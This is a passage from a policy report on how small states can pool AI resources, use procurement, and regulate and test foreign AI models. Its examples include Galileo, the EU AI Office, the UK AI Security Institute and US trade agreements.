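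Members might worry about sending their data to a common site. The article suggests federated learning, in which each country trains the model on its own data and shares only the changes to the weights. France's computing agency and the University of Bristol are working on this. Nobody has yet trained a frontier model this way across several countries, and connections between distant sites are much slower than those inside a data centre.

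Brookings proposes a looser arrangement in which members would pool resources that need scale, such as large training runs, computing, testing and some datasets, while each government and company kept control of its own applications. Members would concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and factories, where buyers care about who operates a system as well as its cost. They would adapt an American or Chinese open-weight model instead of training a new one when they could do so safely.

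The plan relies mainly on public procurement. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on purchases, or 13.6 percent of GDP. Participating governments would commit a fixed share of their purchases in certain categories and open their tenders to one another's suppliers. A company with such orders can borrow against them, as Airbus did with its first aircraft. If Estonia's public purchases were the same share of GDP as the EU average, they would total about €5.4 billion a year. Committing 1 percent would provide €54 million, almost five times what a contribution of $10 per person would raise, and much of it would pay for things the state was going to buy anyway. However, Estonia might have to accept a worse or more expensive product than it could get from an American company.

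Brookings compares two European projects to show what a shared effort needs. Airbus had a company responsible for delivery, its own balance sheet and binding orders. Gaia-X, a plan for a federated European cloud, had a standards association, little capital and no product that any single party had to deliver. It never produced a competitor to the American clouds.

Canada and Germany, neither of them a small state, formed a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026. Their ministers signed a declaration of intent on AI, covering subjects that include secure computing, research and skilled staff. They did not announce a joint budget, and a declaration of intent doesn't create voting rights or a right to use anything. The alliance may lead to real projects, but on those terms it looks more like Gaia-X than Airbus.

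### Money, sites and purposes

The case for a joint frontier model holds only if the members can pool enough money and agree on a site and a purpose, and if each member has access it can enforce.

Suppose a broad group of countries paid ten dollars per inhabitant every year.

| Contributors | People | Ten dollars a head |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 450 million | $4.5 billion |
| Japan and South Korea | 175 million | $1.8 billion |
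| Britain, Canada and Australia | 137 million | $1.4 billion |
| Switzerland, Norway and Singapore | 21 million | $0.2 billion |
| Total | 783 million | $7.8 billion |

Anthropic spent more than this total on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Matching that rate of spending would cost the group about $50 per person each year. The €2 billion in committed public funding for the gigafactories would cover three weeks of Anthropic's spending.

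But the group would not have to serve Anthropic's customers. If a frontier training run costs $500 million and accounts for 10 to 23 percent of a developer's research computing, as at the three companies examined earlier, the group's research computing would cost between $2 billion and $5 billion in total. On these assumptions, the group could afford a frontier model today. By 2028, when the first gigafactories might open, a single run would cost $6 billion. If the group's budget stayed the same, the formula from the section on national models gives a lag of four to eleven months. The actual lag would probably be longer than the formula's estimate, as it was for Apertus.

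The best open-weight models are already about that close to the frontier, and members can download them for free. As with a national model, the money would mainly buy protection for when foreign developers stop publishing weights, and each new version would still need Nvidia's chips. The first premise therefore holds if the members actually pay and keep raising their payments. Brookings estimates that even its own plan would take several hundred billion dollars over several years, and concedes that the most likely European and national sources could provide only tens of billions.

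Agreement on a site has been harder to reach. Brookings describes EU members competing over where the computing facilities go, whose company leads and who gets the jobs. The gigafactory programme settles this by spreading sites over at least seven countries. This is fair to the members but makes it harder to train a frontier model, which works best with as many chips as possible in one place.

The gigafactories must also serve researchers, start-ups, industry and public authorities. The tender lets large cloud companies act as anchor customers, whose services "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty". Open Future points out that these customers are likely to include the companies Europe wants to depend on less. The regulation allows the EU to give free computing time to projects that build open frontier models, but the EU can buy time worth at most 17 percent of the cost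 of a site's computing equipment. At a site with 100,000 accelerators, those projects would get at most 17,000, even if researchers and start-ups used none of the EU's share.

### The Galileo precedent

Europe has built its own version of an American system before, when it created the Galileo satellite navigation system alongside GPS. The US military owns GPS and deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until May 2000. Washington promised to keep the full signal available, but European governments did not want their ships, aircraft and power grids to rely on that promise.

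Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, took much longer and cost much more than planned. Early estimates were a little over €3 billion, and private investors were supposed to pay for most of the satellites' deployment. Their consortium collapsed in 2007, and the EU took over the bill, which had reached about €10 billion by 2020. Member states also argued over the ground stations, and Spain opposed a deal in 2007 before it won the prospect of a control centre. Galileo's first services began in December 2016, eight years late.

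Galileo was nevertheless a success. It is more accurate than GPS for ordinary users, and people in Malta receive the same open signal as people in France. Europe gained a system it controls without its citizens having to give up GPS. Most phones use both, so when Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, they kept working by using GPS.

AI is a less favourable case than satellite navigation because frontier models keep improving. Galileo was still useful despite its delay because GPS did much the same job in 2016 as in 2008. A frontier model that arrived eight years late would be useless as a frontier model, and even an 18-month delay would put it behind models that can be downloaded for free. Galileo is a better precedent for sharing computing resources, or for building a dependable second-best model, than for competing with Anthropic and OpenAI at the frontier.

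Britain had paid more than £1 billion towards the Galileo satellite system, but when it left the EU it lost its right to the encrypted signal for governments and armed forces. A shared AI model could be safer in this respect, because once a member has the weights, the others can deny it only later versions. A small state should therefore insist on receiving the weights and not just an account on a common service.

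### Dependence on larger neighbours

A small member state that reduces its dependence on the United States may come to depend on France or Germany instead. Under the EU's regulation, selecting gigafactories requires the support of the EU itself and of at least 55 percent of the participating member states, representing at least 65 percent of their combined population. Estonia counts as much as Germany toward the 55 percent but has only 0.3 percent of the EU's population. Once a site exists, the states' votes on its public oversight are proportional to their financial contributions. If the states together paid €510 million for the moderate site in the example, Estonia's €5 million would give it 1 percent of their votes. Decisions need 75 percent, so Estonia could not pass or block one by itself.

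Large members also put themselves first in emergencies. In March 2020, France and Germany restricted exports of medical masks, even to other EU countries that were short of them.

Shared projects can also come to depend on a regional company. In July 2026 the European Commission's translation department released an open model for all 24 official EU languages. Slator reports that it is built on Mistral's Mixtral. If Mistral stopped publishing weights, or an American company bought it, the Commission might need a new base for its next version.

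The reply to this objection is that dependence on the EU differs from dependence on Washington because it comes with rights and votes. Estonia's minister has a seat in the Council that adopted the gigafactory regulation. The regulation is public and sets each state's share of computing time by formula. A site's operator needs approval from a body that includes the states that paid before it can move critical assets out of the EU, or change who ultimately controls the site in a way that affects the states' interests. The EU's Court of Justice has jurisdiction over the hosting agreement. Estonia had no part in the system that produced Lutnick's letter, which came without a draft, a vote or a formula.

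These rights are slow to enforce. The joint undertaking signs the contracts on the states' behalf, so Estonia would usually have to persuade it to act, and a court case can take more than a year. The mask restrictions show that EU members do sometimes withhold supplies from one another. The Commission had those restrictions relaxed within weeks, but countries outside the EU could not have relied on it to do the same for them. For EU members, the objection is a good reason to keep a domestic fallback, but not a good reason to stay out of shared projects.

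Small states in some regions have no enforceable right to shared AI models or computing. Uruguay has no treaty right to the next Latam-GPT. The Caribbean Community has a court that can rule on its treaty, but it has no shared AI computing. Chatham House argues that sharing works best when states face a common threat, trust one another and can enforce discipline, and that smaller groups such as the Nordic countries may coordinate more easily than the whole EU. It also argues that states that act together are harder to isolate or coerce individually.

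A group may need that protection. In August, Reuters reported on a draft letter from the US State Department about Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains that the EU, Japan and South Korea have joined. According to Brookings, the draft tells governments that they can't combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese organisation, and it is unclear whether Washington sent the letter. But the wording could also cover a joint project among American allies, and Estonia would find such a letter harder to ignore than Germany would.

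### The AI Playbook for Small States

Small states can also share experience without a common court or budget. Singapore and Rwanda produced the AI Playbook for Small States for the Forum of Small States and presented it at a United Nations summit in September 2024. Yew and colleagues interpret the playbook as redefining sovereignty, with small states gaining control through recognised coalitions that pool their demand and talent rather than through isolation.

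The playbook's approach is more useful to the island state than a vote on a gigafactory, even though the playbook provides no computing time and no right to any model. The island could copy a tender that worked for a neighbour, or share a lawyer who has already negotiated with the same vendor.

As a next step, ten islands of 60,000 people each could share an eight-chip server. Each island would pay $48,000 for the hardware and $20,000 a year toward the salaries of two engineers. The server couldn't handle the everyday work of ten civil services, but it could run a large open-weight model for urgent cases and sensitive records. The islands would have to agree on a hurricane-safe building and on whose requests go first in an emergency. Each should also keep a copy of the model's weights and its own records at home, in case it has a dispute with the host island.

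## Regulating and testing AI made abroad

Ten islands that share a server can set the rules for it, but most of the AI their people use will still run abroad under a foreign company's terms. Governments can pass laws about that AI too, but what those laws achieve depends mainly on whom they bind.

### Provider, user and public body

Suppose an insurer in the island state of 60,000 people uses an American model to assess claims, and the model starts rejecting too many claims from elderly customers. The government could make a rule for the provider, the insurer, or its own agencies if they use the same model. EU law calls an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, such as the insurer, a "deployer".

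| Who must obey | Example of a rule | How the island enforces it | What it needs from the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider | Disclose safety tests and report serious incidents | Fines it may never collect, or a block on the service | Nearly everything |
| The insurer | An employee must review every rejected claim | Inspections, fines and the insurer's licence | Nothing, unless the rule concerns how the model was made |
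| A public body | No purchase before a test on local cases | Budgets and ministerial instructions | Ordinary customer access |

An island state's regulator can hold a local insurer responsible for claims decided by a foreign AI model, because the insurer has an office, a licence and a bank account there. The regulator doesn't need to know how the model works. It can pick 200 rejected claims, have an experienced assessor decide them again, and fine the insurer if too many decisions were wrong. The insurer then has to change its instructions to the model, buy a different one or give the work back to its staff. This is somewhat unfair, because a local company pays for a foreign company's mistakes, but it requires no cooperation from abroad. A rule that made the insurer prove what data the model was trained on would not work, since the insurer can't find out.

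Rules for organisations also don't cover people who use a chatbot at home. When a teenager asks one for medical advice, only the provider is responsible for the answer. Britain relies largely on rules that apply where people use AI, but a minister quoted in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* said the government had also taken powers in 2026 to bring unregulated chatbots under the law.

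Governments can regulate public bodies most easily. Shareef, the former Maldivian minister, proposes five requirements for these bodies and their vendors. Systems that decide eligibility must keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. Every automated decision must come with an explanation and a human reviewer who can overturn it. Vendors must announce any change to the model that affects eligibility. They must also keep citizens' data in the country and deposit a copy of the model with a third party. Finally, they must list their subcontractors and sources of training data. A government can start with the requirements it can manage and add the rest later.

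The island's tax office could start keeping the logs and appoint the reviewer next month. The other requirements need a vendor's consent. A company that builds an identity register for one government might deposit its model with a third party, but Anthropic is unlikely to do so for a customer that pays $390,000 a year. If a provider won't announce its updates, the office can give the model the same 50 letters every week and check whether the replies change.

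### What the European market buys

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Office has been able to request information from providers of general-purpose models, ask for access to a model to evaluate it, and require providers to reduce risks. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, and the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The maximum is €15 million if that is higher. The powers cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, and refusing to supply information is itself an offence, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

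Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, adds that the office can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can ask for its source code. If a provider offers to fix a problem, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the case.

A fine works only if paying it costs the provider less than leaving the market. A provider with worldwide turnover of $50 billion would risk an EU fine of up to $1.5 billion. If a tenth of the EU's 450 million people paid it $20 a month, it would earn $10.8 billion a year there and recover the fine in about seven weeks. The same share of Estonians paying the same price would bring in $31 million a year. If Estonia imposed the same fine under a similar law of its own, the provider would need 48 years of Estonian sales to recover it, so it would leave. Estonia benefits from the EU's stronger threat because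 it is a member.

The EU's powers have limits too. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the AI Office has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. The office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", or talks with the provider's engineers, and to use its formal powers only if these fail. A fine can also bring retaliation. When Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would face serious consequences.

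The act also applies to models that a provider places on the European market. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the AI Office would have a weak claim to inspect it, even though attackers may one day use a similar model against European hospitals and banks. In July, before its new powers began, the Commission was still asking Anthropic for access to Mythos. Its spokesman said at the time that EU legislation was not up for negotiation, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*.

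### Enforcement in Ireland and Singapore

Ireland, with about five and a half million people, has one of the strongest records of any small state against large AI companies. Google, Meta and X have their European headquarters in Dublin, which makes the Irish data protection regulator their lead supervisor under EU privacy law. In June 2024, Meta postponed training its models on Europeans' public posts at the regulator's request. Meta began the training a year later, with clearer notices and an objection form. In August 2024, the regulator took X to the High Court, and X agreed to stop using certain posts by European users to train its model Grok.

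Ireland, a small state, therefore changed how two American companies trained their models. But it relied on a law that covers the whole EU, and the companies had come to Dublin partly for its low taxes. Those taxes may also make Ireland reluctant to punish them. When its regulator found in 2023 that Meta had unlawfully sent data to the United States, it did not propose a fine. The other European regulators overruled it, and Meta had to pay €1.2 billion.

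Singapore has no general AI law, but in October 2024 it passed a narrow one against realistic fakes of election candidates. During a campaign, nobody may publish AI-generated or digitally altered content that shows a candidate saying or doing something they didn't. The authorities can order a social media company to remove such content, and a company that refuses faces a fine of up to one million Singapore dollars. The authorities don't have to find out which model made the fake, so the law works just as well against fakes made in another country with an open-weight model on a laptop.

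The law first applied to the general election of May 2025. In the best-known order of that campaign, the government told Meta to block ordinary Facebook posts by foreigners, but it did so under older election rules. The deepfake law has therefore had little testing, though the order to Meta suggests that Singapore can make a platform act within days. Meta has its Asian headquarters in Singapore, whereas the island state has no such office to send an order to.

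### Products that arrived late

Providers sometimes respond to strict rules by keeping a product out of a market. In May 2023, Google launched its chatbot Bard in 180 countries but not in the EU, where the Irish regulator wanted more information about privacy. Bard reached the EU in July. OpenAI's video generator Sora reached the EU and Britain in February 2025, less than three months after the United States. Apple's AI features for the iPhone reached the EU about five months after the United States, a delay Apple blamed on a European competition law.

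In the EU, a market of 450 million people, strict rules have so far delayed AI products by a few months, which is similar to the lag of the best open-weight models. A provider that holds back a product has much less reason to release it later in a small market. Small neighbours can also lose access to a product because of rules they didn't make. Switzerland has no equivalent of the AI Act, but it also had to wait for Sora.

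A government can also restrict a foreign AI service until its provider agrees to changes. In March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country and restored it four weeks later, with age checks and a way to object to the use of personal data. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. Both lifted the block within about three weeks, after X promised better safeguards.

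All three countries have more than 30 million people, and many other governments complained about Grok at the same time. If the island blocked the service alone, the company would probably not change anything. The block would still keep most residents off the service, because the island needs only its own telecoms companies to enforce it. Residents could get around it with a VPN, a program that routes traffic through another country. The island's best option is to join a block that larger countries have already begun.

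### The British AI Security Institute

Britain founded the AI Security Institute in 2023, and leading companies have since let it test their models before release, though no law requires them to. The institute looks for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping someone make a biological weapon. It has more than a hundred technical experts, according to the AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether the institute would receive binding regulatory functions, the government stressed its commitment to scientific research, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

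In early September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute. This was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same week.

The explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until US agencies had tested them. The Office of the National Cyber Director made the request, and a British official confirmed it the next day, as Stan recounts. Koopman (2026), in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*, quotes an American official who said Washington wanted to make sure its own systems were secure first, "because they're American companies",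 and who called this the policy for every new frontier model. Astra's test is consistent with that policy if American agencies had already seen the model.

Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days before the report, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes these models as covered by the request. The institute could still buy access to them once they were on sale, like any other customer, but it lost the weeks before release, when a company still has time to fix flaws that testers find. It lost more with Mythos 5.1, because that model never went on public sale.

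The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision and that companies could again share models with the institute before release, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the change to Narayan's behind-the-scenes lobbying and says it covers unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

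The episode was short, and voluntary testing is still useful. Companies benefit when the institute finds a weakness before criminals do, and Britain gets to examine a model before it goes on sale, which the EU's formal powers don't guarantee. But either the companies or the US government could end that access. The American and British governments had signed a memorandum of understanding on joint testing in April 2024, but such memoranda are rarely legally binding, and Britain had no court to appeal to. It regained access because it is a close intelligence partner of the United States, with a respected laboratory and a minister whose calls US officials answer. Estonia would have found it much harder to regain access, and the island would not have had access in the first place.

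A legal right to inspect would have helped against this request, because a company that faces a European fine has a good reason to tell the White House that it can't comply. It would not help much against an order like Lutnick's in June, which threatened criminal penalties. The company would then have to break one country's law, and would probably break the foreign one. The reported reversal did not settle the rule for other countries, which Conner still listed as an open question two days later.

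The institute needed no one's permission to test Kimi K3.1 Pro because Moonshot had published the weights. The same applies to testing any open-weight model.

### Tests a small state can run

A small state can learn a lot about a foreign model by testing it as a customer. Suppose Estonia's pension agency wants to know whether a model gives correct advice and serves people equally well in Russian and Estonian. Staff write 1,500 realistic cases in both languages and send all 3,000 versions to the model through the API. Lawyers then grade the replies without knowing which model wrote them.

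At Fable 5's launch price, 3,000 requests the size of the tax official's letter would cost $450. Grading the replies, at five minutes each and $40 an hour, would cost $10,000. If the agency repeated the test every quarter and employed two specialists at $100,000 each to run it, the yearly bill would be about $242,000, nearly all of it for labor.

The number of test cases determines how much the agency can conclude. If testers find no serious error in n replies, they can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below roughly 3/n. After 500 replies without a serious error, the rate could still be as high as 0.6 percent. After 3,000, that upper limit falls to 0.1 percent. This holds only if the test cases resemble the letters citizens send and the provider hasn't changed the model since the test.

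An API test also leaves the provider's filters on, so the agency can't tell what the model would do if a criminal got past them. With stored weights, the agency can also switch off the model's refusals, and it can test in private on a version that stays the same. Estonia could run these tests on the eight-chip server described earlier at night, when officials don't need it.

Small states should leave testing for the most dangerous abilities to larger testers. The British institute warned in July that cheap tests can understate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A model that fails at an attack after an hour may succeed after a day, so a ministry with a small budget could wrongly conclude that it is harmless. RUSI's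 *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that outside testers will also need more access as models improve, and small states are in a weak position to get it.

In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, the Australian member of parliament Chaney (2026) proposes spending 100 million Australian dollars a year on the country's institute, which gives an idea of what a full national institute costs. At the same rate per resident, Estonia would spend about three million US dollars, enough to employ 30 people but not to buy computers. The island would have about 140,000 US dollars, enough to employ one good engineer. Shareef reports that data protection authorities in small island states have between one and five technical staff.

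Small states have to rely on other countries' test results for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The British institute says that it informs allied governments as well as its own, and it publishes many of its findings. The American testing centre, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, publishes some too. It is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, but according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Its findings on Chinese models may still be accurate, but a foreign government should look for a second source before banning a model because of them. Small states should spend their own testing money on what nobody else is likely to test, such as how well a model knows Estonian pension law.

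### Digital clauses in trade agreements

A state can also give up some of its power to regulate in a trade agreement. Since October 2025, the United States has signed "agreements on reciprocal trade", in which partners accept American terms in return for lower tariffs. Malaysia and Cambodia were first, followed by El Salvador, Guatemala, Argentina, Bangladesh, Taiwan and Indonesia in January and February 2026. Of these eight, only El Salvador, with about six million people, is a small state. The agreements are similar, but not every clause is in all of them.

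Malaysia's trade agreement with the United States has some of the clearest digital terms. Malaysia may not impose "digital services taxes, or similar taxes, that discriminate against U.S. companies", whether in law or in fact. It must ensure "the cross-border transfer of data by electronic means across trusted borders", with appropriate protections. It may not require American companies to hand over "source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business there. And it must consult Washington before signing a digital trade agreement with another country that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests".

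The words "in fact" matter most for AI, because a tax or safety law that never mentions the United States can still fall mainly on American companies if it applies only above a high threshold. Canada's digital services tax applied to companies with more than €750 million in worldwide revenue, most of them American. Canada abandoned it in June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks. A small state that copied the EU's rules for the most powerful models could face a similar complaint, since nearly all the companies those rules cover are American or Chinese.

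The data clause would make it hard to introduce a localization law as broad as Rwanda's. The source code clause could obstruct inspection, depending on how a court or an arbitrator reads it. Refusing to let a model be sold until the regulator has seen its code is plainly a condition for doing business, but asking for the code after an accident may not be. The 2020 trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada resolves this ambiguity by letting regulators demand source code "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". Small states negotiating with Washington should ask for the same wording.

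Rules for local organisations are much less likely to cause a dispute. If every insurer must have an employee review rejected claims, the rule applies equally whether the insurer uses an American, Chinese or Swiss model, and nobody has to disclose code. A ministry is also unlikely to cause a dispute by testing a model before buying it, as long as it tests all bidders' models in the same way.

It is unclear how long the trade agreements will remain binding. Malaysia signed to keep the US tariff on most of its goods at 19 percent. In February 2026, the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs on which that agreement was based. But the United States can impose tariffs under other laws, so a country that exports much of its output there may keep its promises on data and source code even if it could legally drop them.
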